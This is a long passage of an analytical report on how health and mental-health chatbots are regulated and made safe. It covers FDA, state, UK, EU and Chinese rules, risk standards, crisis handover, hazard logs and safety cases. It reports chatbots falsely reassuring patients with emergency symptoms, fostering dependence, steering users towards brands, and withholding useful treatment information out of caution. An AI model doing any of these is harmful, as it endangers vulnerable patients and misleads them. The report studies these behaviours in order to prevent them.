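The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also classifies products by intended use. A low-risk product that promotes a healthy lifestyle counts as general wellness, and the FDA does not review it before sale. An app in this category can claim to promote relaxation or help manage stress, two of the examples in Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). If it claims to treat an anxiety disorder, it becomes a device, even if the conversations are the same.

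On 6 January 2026, the FDA updated its policies on wellness products and clinical decision-support software. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the changes as a relaxation of the rules. Decision-support software can stay outside device regulation if clinicians can understand and independently review its recommendations. That exemption covers tools for health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly cannot rely on it. Wellness products must still avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes.

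On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee therefore mostly discussed products that the FDA had not yet authorised, rather than the general assistants that millions of people already used.

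The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to imagine an adult with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try a prescription chatbot. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw benefits, such as earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They also wanted labels to warn about overuse and state clearly that the chatbot is not a human therapist.

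The committee thought a waiting list might be a poor comparison in trials of such devices. The Therabot trial used one, which is a weakness. The committee also wanted researchers to count missed warning signs and harmful events. When the FDA changed the scenario to a chatbot sold without a prescription, members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

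Public speakers disagreed about the boundary between wellness and treatment. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the categories overlap, because a user with a mild problem can quickly reach a crisis. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning, which is a problem in a scenario about such a patient. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that current rules already deal with the main risks of wellness tools and that well-designed products can bring benefits at low risk. He may be right about the average user, but a product's wellness label stays the same if a user becomes suicidal after downloading it.

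Another speaker, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, warned that a company might use FDA approval to defend itself when injured patients seek compensation.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that regulation under the paper's approach would depend on how medically important a device's task is and how independently the device acts. Devices would be tested somewhat as doctors are, first on benchmarks and then in a clinical setting. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy, so companies have no new duties yet.

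MedTech Dive reported that by September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. A pilot programme lets some companies supply products without prior authorisation while they collect data. One of these companies, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI. Patients can therefore receive AI therapy under FDA supervision before the agency has decided what evidence such a product needs.

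### What some US states forbid

Several states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) mentions Illinois as one of them. The laws in this table all passed in 2025, and the two Californian ones took effect in January 2026:

| Law | Main rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic conversations or decisions to AI | The state's professional regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 |
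| Nevada, therapy | Companies may not claim that an AI can provide professional mental health care | State health officials, with fines of up to $15,000 |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | Companies must identify the chatbot as AI, may not sell users' health data and may not target ads using what users write | The state's consumer protection division, with fines of up to $2,500 |
| California, companion chatbots | Companies need a procedure for suicidal users and must remind known minors to take breaks | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
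| California, professional titles | An AI may not use words or titles that suggest its advice comes from a licensed health professional | The boards that license those professions |

State laws target different dangers. Illinois treats an AI therapist as an unlicensed therapist, so even an excellent one is illegal. Utah allows the product but restricts what the company can do with information patients disclose, which directly addresses commercial pressures that a therapy ban does not address. California's law on companion chatbots focuses on emergencies and children.

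The laws also differ from European device law in how they treat a chatbot's name. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot sold as an "AI doctor" might not be a medical device in the EU if it only gave general information. In California, the name could be illegal even if every answer was correct. California's rule is sensible for patients who defer to doctors, because the title itself may persuade them.

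Illinois's approach could leave some people worse off. A person who cannot afford a therapist loses access to a dedicated therapy chatbot, but can still ask a general assistant the same questions. If the assistant is less safe than the banned product, that person faces more risk, and the risk is harder to see. The argument for the ban is that no AI therapist has yet been shown in long, independent trials to be safe for seriously ill people. An exception for products with good evidence would address both concerns.

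### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI as software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Intended purpose is a core principle in the UK too. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop the agency held in February 2026 on how to define and test the scope of that purpose. This is especially hard for a language model, which can answer questions far outside the purpose its maker declared.

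In 2023 the MHRA wrote that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medical use probably would be. Britain still classifies devices under rules based on older EU law, so a chatbot may face lighter checks there than in the EU.

China has proposed rules for AI services based on emotional interaction instead of medical purpose. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covers services for the Chinese public that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to watch for signs of harmful use, and a person would have to take over the conversation when a user seemed at risk of self-harm. The service would suggest a break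 after two hours of continuous use and could not imitate an older user's relatives.

These rules match the evidence on dependence better than a wellness label does, and they would have applied to a character like the one that invited Thongbue Wongbandue to New York. They would also require constant monitoring of private conversations, and the same draft bans content that the state considers harmful to national interests. The regulator's draft has no legal force and the final version may differ, so it is not a reliable guide to what companies must do now.

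### Who has to report an incident

Makers of medical devices must report serious harm to regulators. In the EU they generally have 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. US device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. Britain shortened its general limit to 15 days in June 2025.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not the model has a medical purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these incidents include serious harm to someone's mental or physical health if the model led to it directly or indirectly, or if there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. Developers must also report what they have done about the problem. This duty has existed since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

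That is an important improvement, but it relies on the developer finding out. A patient who follows bad advice may never tell the company, and a relative may not know which chatbot the patient used. In the United States, device reporting rules cover only medical devices, so OpenAI had no duty under them to report the case of a man who was poisoned by bromide. The case became public because his doctors wrote it up. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users.

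### Whether a disclaimer keeps a general assistant outside the rules

Many patients use a general-purpose assistant whose terms state that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The effect of that sentence varies widely:

| Rules | Do they reach such an assistant? | Public enforcement against one |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploitation | Yes, if its effects meet the conditions | None apparent |
| EU device law | Usually not, unless its features or advertising show a medical purpose | None apparent |
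| FDA device rules | Not at present | None apparent |
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | Probably not, if the company doesn't offer or advertise therapy | Unclear |
| Utah chatbot law | Possibly, if a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition | Unclear |
| California companion law | Possibly, if it can keep up a human-like relationship | Unclear |
| UK device rules | Usually not, if the developer makes no medical claims | None apparent |
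| China's draft measures | Yes, if it interacts emotionally with users | A draft cannot be enforced |

Regulators have been more willing to use related rules. The FDA sent the wearables company Whoop a warning letter in 2025 because it considered Whoop's blood-pressure feature an unauthorised medical device, although the company had presented it as a wellness feature. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million the same year over its handling of personal data and its lack of effective age checks. In the United States, the state lawsuits against OpenAI partly concern how it presented ChatGPT's safety.

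Disclaimers can legitimately help show what a product is for. If the law ignored purpose, a search engine or word processor could become a medical device whenever a patient typed in a symptom, and no regulator could inspect them all. But a disclaimer is weak evidence of purpose when the rest of the product contradicts it. EU device law covers products with both medical and non-medical purposes, and regulators can consider advertising as well as instructions. A company that invites people to connect their medical records, explains their blood results and advertises how many patients it helps may struggle to convince a court that its product has no medical purpose.

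## Safeguards, safety standards and the argument for release

A company that wants to release a health chatbot responsibly can use the method that makers of medical devices and hospital software already follow, even before lawmakers decide whether the chatbot is a medical device. These makers list the ways a product could hurt someone, reduce each risk, and write down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The method suits chatbots fairly well, but the main standards mostly concern products that fail or that people operate wrongly. A chatbot can also harm a patient by winning their trust while it works as intended.

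### What ECRI's ranking means

ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to patient records and counterfeit medical products. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* lists incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests as the basis for the selection. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report* adds surveys of ECRI's members and literature reviews. The ranking is therefore an expert judgement rather than a measured injury rate, and it does not show that chatbots hurt more patients than the other nine hazards.

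ECRI's examples concern wrong information more than influence. When its staff asked whether they could place an electrode used in surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, a chatbot wrongly said yes, which could have caused burns. The staff tested only general chatbots, not health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

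ECRI advises users to learn the limits of these tools and to check answers with a knowledgeable source. A nurse with colleagues nearby can do that, but someone with psychosis who is alone at night mostly can't, so the company has to build protection for them into the product.

### What the existing standards require

ISO 14971, the main standard for medical devices, sets out a process for managing risk (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2019). ISO confirmed this edition, the third, in March 2025, so it is still current. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks and keeps monitoring them after release. It also has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not specify acceptable levels.

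Two of the standard's definitions fit chatbots well. Harm includes any injury or damage to people's health, intended or not. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". Health questions are foreseeable to a company that publishes how many millions of people ask its assistant about their health. The process can also cover products that are not medical devices, so the maker of a general assistant could adopt it voluntarily.

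However, the defined terms do not include exploitation. The introduction mentions vulnerable groups only as one factor in how people perceive risk. A manufacturer could estimate the average risk across all users and never calculate a risk difference. The loss of a patient's savings, without damage to her health, would also be hard to fit into the definition of harm.

The guidance ISO published in June 2026 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning does not fill the gap, because it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", since a language model is a machine-learning model and some devices use one only to sort inputs into categories. ISO's guidance lists overtrust as a hazard, which would be just as relevant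 to a chatbot.

Under the current version of the usability standard IEC 62366-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), manufacturers assess and reduce the risks of correct use and of use errors, such as pressing the wrong button. The process can identify risks from abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. The obsessive patient with the mole makes no use error, because typing a question and reading the reply is how the product works. A company might argue that every health question is abnormal use because its terms forbid medical use. This argument is weak if the company knows how people use the product, but if it succeeded, the usability process would not assess or reduce the patient's risk.

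The NHS in England has one standard, DCB0129, for companies that make health software and another, DCB0160, for organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. Software companies have to keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. When a patient downloads a chatbot at home, no care organisation has deployed it, so nobody has to do the checks in DCB0160. Focus groups in 2025 found that the standards lacked requirements for AI and needed stronger requirements for monitoring after release. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

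BSI's *BS 30440:2023* (2023) is a British standard written specifically for AI in healthcare. An auditor can check a product against each of its clauses, which cover clinical benefit, performance, ethics and fair outcomes. Sujan (2023) explains that the standard follows a product through five phases, from inception to monitoring. Its coverage of fair outcomes comes closer to a risk difference than anything in ISO 14971. However, the standard gets much of its force from hospitals that refuse to buy uncertified products, and consumer chatbots have no such buyer.

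ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers how an organisation manages AI, including impact assessments, monitoring, internal audits and corrective action (iTeh, *Information technology*). The assessments include psychological wellbeing and the needs of vulnerable groups. ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5* gives children, the elderly and workers as examples of these groups, and a company could add sick people. ISO/IEC 42005 provides separate guidance on assessing AI's effects on individuals (ISO, 2025). But a well-run process for assessing AI does not show that a particular chatbot is safe.

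The World Health Organization's guidance on large multi-modal models, first issued in January 2024, comes closest to recommending that a risk difference be reported. It recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by type of user, for example by age or disability. The guidance is only advice, however, and sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

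### Detecting a crisis and handing over to a person

None of these documents tells developers which safeguards work. Liu distinguishes between evidence-based proposals, ethical commitments, and designs that nobody has yet tested in practice, and describes all of them as ways to reduce risk rather than guarantees.

A crisis safeguard works only if software recognises that someone is in danger and somebody then helps. The disappearing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health showed that recognition can be unreliable. There is even less evidence on whether the help works. Staff supervised the conversations in the Therabot trial, but the trial did not compare Therabot with and without this supervision.

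Handover is also expensive. Suppose a service has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of planning suicide, the same share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. An invented detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people who are in danger and 9,985 who are not, so the share of correct alarms is:

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

If every alarm led to a fifteen-minute conversation with a trained person, the service would need about 2,800 hours of work a week, or roughly 75 full-time staff. A service with 800 million users would need about 60,000 staff. A cheaper design would show a helpline number to everyone who is flagged and arrange a conversation only for those who accept one or whose next messages suggest immediate danger. But some of the people at greatest risk would decline.

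The person who takes over also has to read at least part of the conversation. Many users assume that what they tell a sympathetic chatbot is confidential, and Liu points out that the main US health privacy law does not cover many such products. If users learn that certain words bring a stranger into the conversation, some suicidal people will avoid those words and go undetected. A company should still explain its handover policy in advance, because a patient who discovers it during a crisis may never confide in anyone again.

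Developers can avoid staffing costs by having the chatbot refuse to talk about suicide. When someone admits a suicidal thought for the first time, the chatbot then gives them a phone number and ends the conversation.

### Intervening before a conversation escalates

Many harmful conversations never become an obvious crisis, so a chatbot also needs to respond to early signs. These could include a third request for reassurance about the same worry, or a business plan that gets more expensive as the night goes on.

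In the message-rewriting experiments by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one safer reply made the following ones only slightly safer, so a single correction is unlikely to be enough. The chatbot would have to keep replying safely. Fan and colleagues' system for older users came closer to this by sending the chatbot hidden guidance whenever it detected a risk. Replies became much safer in the team's own benchmark, but no patients took part, so the benefit in real use could be much smaller.

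Early intervention will sometimes annoy people who are doing nothing unhealthy. A woman whose doctor has changed her dose three times has good reason to ask about the same tablet three times, and she won't welcome a remark about reassurance-seeking. The chatbot could first ask what has changed since her last question. Detecting a pattern across several conversations also requires a stored history, so the company would have to keep records of what some people said when they were most distressed.

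### Limits on personas and session length

The evidence for limiting a chatbot's persona is fairly good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier versions of a model caused more attachment without any detectable benefit to emotional health. A health chatbot that doesn't talk about its own feelings or seek a relationship should therefore create less dependence. But people also found the colder versions less engaging at first, so some patients might give up before getting any help. A sensible limit would ban false claims, such as that the chatbot is human or misses the user, but allow ordinary politeness.

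Time limits have weaker support. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use a chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not test whether making them stop would have helped. The two-hour reminder in China's draft rules might interrupt a manic user who is planning a business all night, but it would not help the woman with Alzheimer's disease who asked about her tablet in three very short conversations. A hard cut-off could also leave a suicidal person without support mid-conversation, so it would need an exception for anyone in danger. Suggesting a break is less risky, although the people who most need a break may be the least likely to take one.

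### What disclaimers do

Disclaimers are probably the cheapest safeguard. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured how often language models include them when people ask about mental health treatment. They wrote 19 short cases, 17 of them about conditions such as depression and anorexia, and two about ordinary stress and grief. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. They followed each version with five questions, one open and the others about medicines, therapy, procedures or apps, and sent every combination three times to 41 models:

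19 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 41 = 35,055 responses

Another language model then checked the responses for two kinds of disclaimer:

| Who appeared to be asking | Advised seeing a professional | Stated that the model was not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |
| Caregiver or patient | 95% | 14% |
| All responses | 85% | 11% |

Twenty-one of the models described themselves as unqualified in fewer than 2% of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

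The 85% figure is less certain than one might expect from the number of responses. People also checked a sample of the responses and found advice to see a professional in only 74% of them. These checkers agreed poorly with one another (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they evidently had different ideas of what counts as such advice. The researchers also sent single messages directly to the models, so the audit does not cover notices that an app displays or what happens to disclaimers later in a conversation.

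A disclaimer may have no effect on the reader. Flathers and colleagues did not study users, but in KFF's poll most people who had asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. If the answers they received were like those in the audit, most of these people had read advice to see a professional and not taken it. Some probably could not afford to. The woman with a fever after chemotherapy also read an accurate warning, followed by a plan for staying at home.

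Caution can also keep useful information from patients. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, the models recommended it to clinicians in 92% of responses, to caregivers in 36% and to patients in 18%. When the question was about drugs, they recommended it to patients in 79% of responses, so a patient who does not ask about drugs may not hear of it.

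The wording may explain part of this gap, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version often gave only symptoms. Some caution is also justified, since the drug is a stimulant and can be dangerous for someone with anorexia or bulimia, who might describe a loss of control over eating in similar words. Flathers and colleagues doubt that chatbots should recommend nothing and attach every possible disclaimer, because people can find the same treatments through a web search.

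### Keeping advertising out of the answer

A company can prevent the shift towards advertised drugs that Omar and colleagues measured by actually keeping ads out of the text that the model reads. It can check this separation by asking the same questions many times with and without an ad on the page and comparing the answers. However, the safeguard may reduce advertising income, which can pay for a free version. If that version disappeared, the patients who lost access would include many who cannot pay for a chatbot or a doctor.

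Separation does not remove every commercial influence. In the *Curbside Chatbots* audit, which involved no ads, responses that mentioned the drug aripiprazole included its best-known brand name 13% of the time for clinicians and 37% of the time for patients. When someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier asked about apps, the models recommended Calm, a commercial meditation app, in 84% of responses, compared with about 1% of responses to the open question. Flathers and colleagues could not tell whether marketing explains these patterns, because models may use more familiar words with patients and repeat the names most common in their training data. Whatever the cause, a company that wants neutral advice has to test for brands as well as ads.

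### One hazard from start to finish

A hazard log is a running record of the ways a product could cause harm, how severe and likely each one is, and what the company has done about it. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* gives an example for digital consent forms. It lists fifteen hazards, including staff being unable to use the forms because of a technical fault. The hazard in the entry below can occur even when the software has no fault, and it harmed the woman who had a fever after chemotherapy.

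| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot reassures a patient who has emergency symptoms and fears hospital |
| Cause | Training for approval favours the answer the patient hopes for, and the patient offers a harmless explanation |
| Harm | The patient delays care and dies |
| First safeguard | When symptoms may be an emergency, the reply opens with one clear instruction and does not help to plan a night at home |
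| Further safeguard | A separate model checks each reply before the patient sees it and blocks any that supports waiting |
| Evidence | Simulated conversations before and after each change, with clinicians checking a sample |
| New risk | More people without an emergency go to hospital, including people with health anxiety |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | A named executive, on the advice of the clinical safety officer, until the next model change |

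Estimating the likelihood requires numbers, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20,000 people a year describe an emergency to the chatbot and want to avoid hospital. Suppose also that a quarter of those who receive a reply that supports waiting delay their care because of it, and that 2% of those who delay die as a result.

| | No safeguard | First safeguard | Both safeguards |
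|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that support waiting | 8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Number of such replies a year | 1,600 | 100 | 20 |
| Patients who delay because of them | 400 | 25 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | almost 100% | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of two or more deaths in a year | almost 100% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Risk score | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The scores come from a matrix in a safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. The matrix combines severity with likelihood on a scale from 1 to 5. One death counts as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic". Without a safeguard, several deaths are almost certain, so the risk gets the highest score.

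The first safeguard cuts expected deaths by 94%, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on which outcome the company scores. A single death is now "possible", which scores 3. Two or more deaths are unlikely but would be catastrophic, so they still score 4, which is unacceptable under the matrix. A company that scored only the single death could release the product with one safeguard, so companies should record both scores in the log and use the higher one.

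If a 0.5% chance counts as negligible, each outcome scores 3 with both safeguards. Under the matrix, a 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further would be impractical. The executive therefore has to explain in writing why the company could not do more, such as paying for nurses these patients could call.

A matrix like this works poorly for very large services. If ten times as many people used the chatbot, the expected deaths would rise to one a year and the score would go back up to 4, although the risk to each patient would still be 1 in 200,000. The company should therefore log both the risk per patient and the total expected deaths, and recalculate the total as the service grows.

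The score also leaves out the benefits. If the chatbot persuaded 500 other reluctant patients a year to go to hospital, then on the same assumptions it would prevent about ten deaths, a hundred times as many as it would still cause. That is a strong argument for releasing it, but not for leaving out the second safeguard if the company can afford it. The executive who accepts the risk will probably never be in the patient's position, so people who have had chemotherapy should review the entry before anyone signs it.

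### Turning the entry into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this hazard, the claim could be: "When users describe a possible emergency and want to avoid hospital, this version supports waiting in no more than 0.1% of conversations. That rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the rate for similar users who do not fear hospital."

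| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers the main ways patients ask for permission to wait | Clinicians and former patients chose the profiles | Real patients ask in ways that none of the profiles included |
| The failure rate is at most 0.1% | No failures in 3,000 independent conversations | Clinicians find harmful replies that the scoring model had passed |
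| Fear of hospital adds at most 0.1 points | The other group's rate cannot be lower than zero | The rate for frightened users turns out to be higher |
| The result applies to the released product | The company tested the same app and version that patients use | The model, its instructions or its search tool changes |
| Clear advice leads patients to seek care | A study in which people read the replies and decide what to do | People read the correct advice and stay at home anyway |

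With no failures, 3,000 conversations are just enough to put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. If even one fails, the company has to run more or withdraw the claim.

The argument is weakest where it extends results from simulated patients to real ones. Simulated users in other studies were more cooperative and articulate than real people, so a chatbot that meets a 0.1% limit in simulation could exceed it in real use. A cautious company would first release the chatbot to a few thousand people who had agreed to let clinicians review their conversations. That group would include few emergencies but would show how frightened people phrase their questions.

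The last step of the argument, from safe replies to safe patients, needs separate evidence. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, people often made worse decisions than the models they consulted, so a perfect score for the replies would not prove that patients were safe. Someone outside the company should look for flaws in each step before release, because the people who built the product want the argument to succeed.

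### Monitoring, side effects and updates

A safety case describes one version of a chatbot at one point in time. According to NSF, manufacturers following the new ISO guidance should decide in advance how often they will check for performance changes, what will lead them to retrain a model and when they will restore an older version. The guidance excludes language models, but a chatbot company could still adopt all three practices.

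An overall failure rate can hide failures among vulnerable users. Liu recommends tracking unsafe advice and the success of crisis handovers separately for different groups, and agreeing in advance how large a gap between groups would start an investigation. This creates a privacy problem, because the company has to know or guess who is ill. It could reduce the intrusion by asking a sample of users for permission and storing only the counts, although people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

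Like drug makers, companies also need reports of side effects to find hazards missing from the log. A thumbs-down button is a poor substitute because patients may like a reply that harms them, and those who die can't report it. Relatives and doctors should be able to report an incident without having a user account, and to say what happened afterwards. Doctors would also have to ask patients about chatbot use, which clinicians in the Danish study seldom did.

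Any update to a model can invalidate earlier evidence of its safety, and companies that build a health product on someone else's model may not know that it has changed. Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models and found that only five offered a dated version that companies could keep using, and that developers can update some of the others without notice. They also cite research in which a model's advice on treating depression shifted although its internal parameters and the prompt had stayed the same.

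Running all 3,000 conversations after every small change may be too slow, so a company might use 300 for minor updates and the full set whenever the model changes. Even if all 300 went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, ten times what the safety case allows. The smaller test would catch an update that made the chatbot much less safe, but it could easily miss a smaller decline, and several small declines can add up. The company should also run the full set at fixed intervals.

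### Whether device methods can keep pace

Critics argue that safety methods designed for medical devices are too slow for general-purpose models. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) says that the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 assume predictable software with fixed logic. The review of those standards began in December 2024, and companies had replaced their leading models several times by the time the consultation closed in September 2026. A general assistant also has no fixed list of uses, so nobody can anticipate every question a frightened person might ask it, whereas the maker of an insulin pump can work through the ways it might deliver the wrong dose.

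Much of this is truer of how institutions write standards than of how a company applies them. ISO 14971 does not depend on a particular technology, so a company can use the 2019 edition for a model it trained last week. The log does not need an entry for every question, because false reassurance in an emergency is one hazard whether the patient has asthma, sepsis or a stroke. The tests still have to include all three. Simulated conversations are quick enough to run before each release, and OpenAI has already promised to let behaviour problems block a release.

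NHS England's focus groups wanted to modernise the standards, and all eleven supported keeping them mandatory. They concluded that no other existing standard could replace them. Many participants work with these standards for a living and could be expected to support them, but the groups also included manufacturers, who bear much of the cost. The groups also favoured stricter requirements for riskier products, so a chatbot that explains opening hours would need less paperwork than one that advises on chest pain.

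The objection is more convincing when applied to outside approval, because an independent reviewer cannot spend months on a product that changes every few weeks. The FDA already partly solves this for AI devices by approving a plan that states in advance what the company may change and which tests each new version must pass. This is harder with a general assistant, because an update meant to improve how it writes code might also change how it answers a question about a fever. Liu's proposal to regulate products by what they enable people to do would at least limit the review to medical answers.

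Hazards that nobody had thought of will still appear, and no method borrowed from medical devices can prevent that. But if a company cannot finish its tests before an update is due, it can keep using the previous version for health questions until the tests are done.
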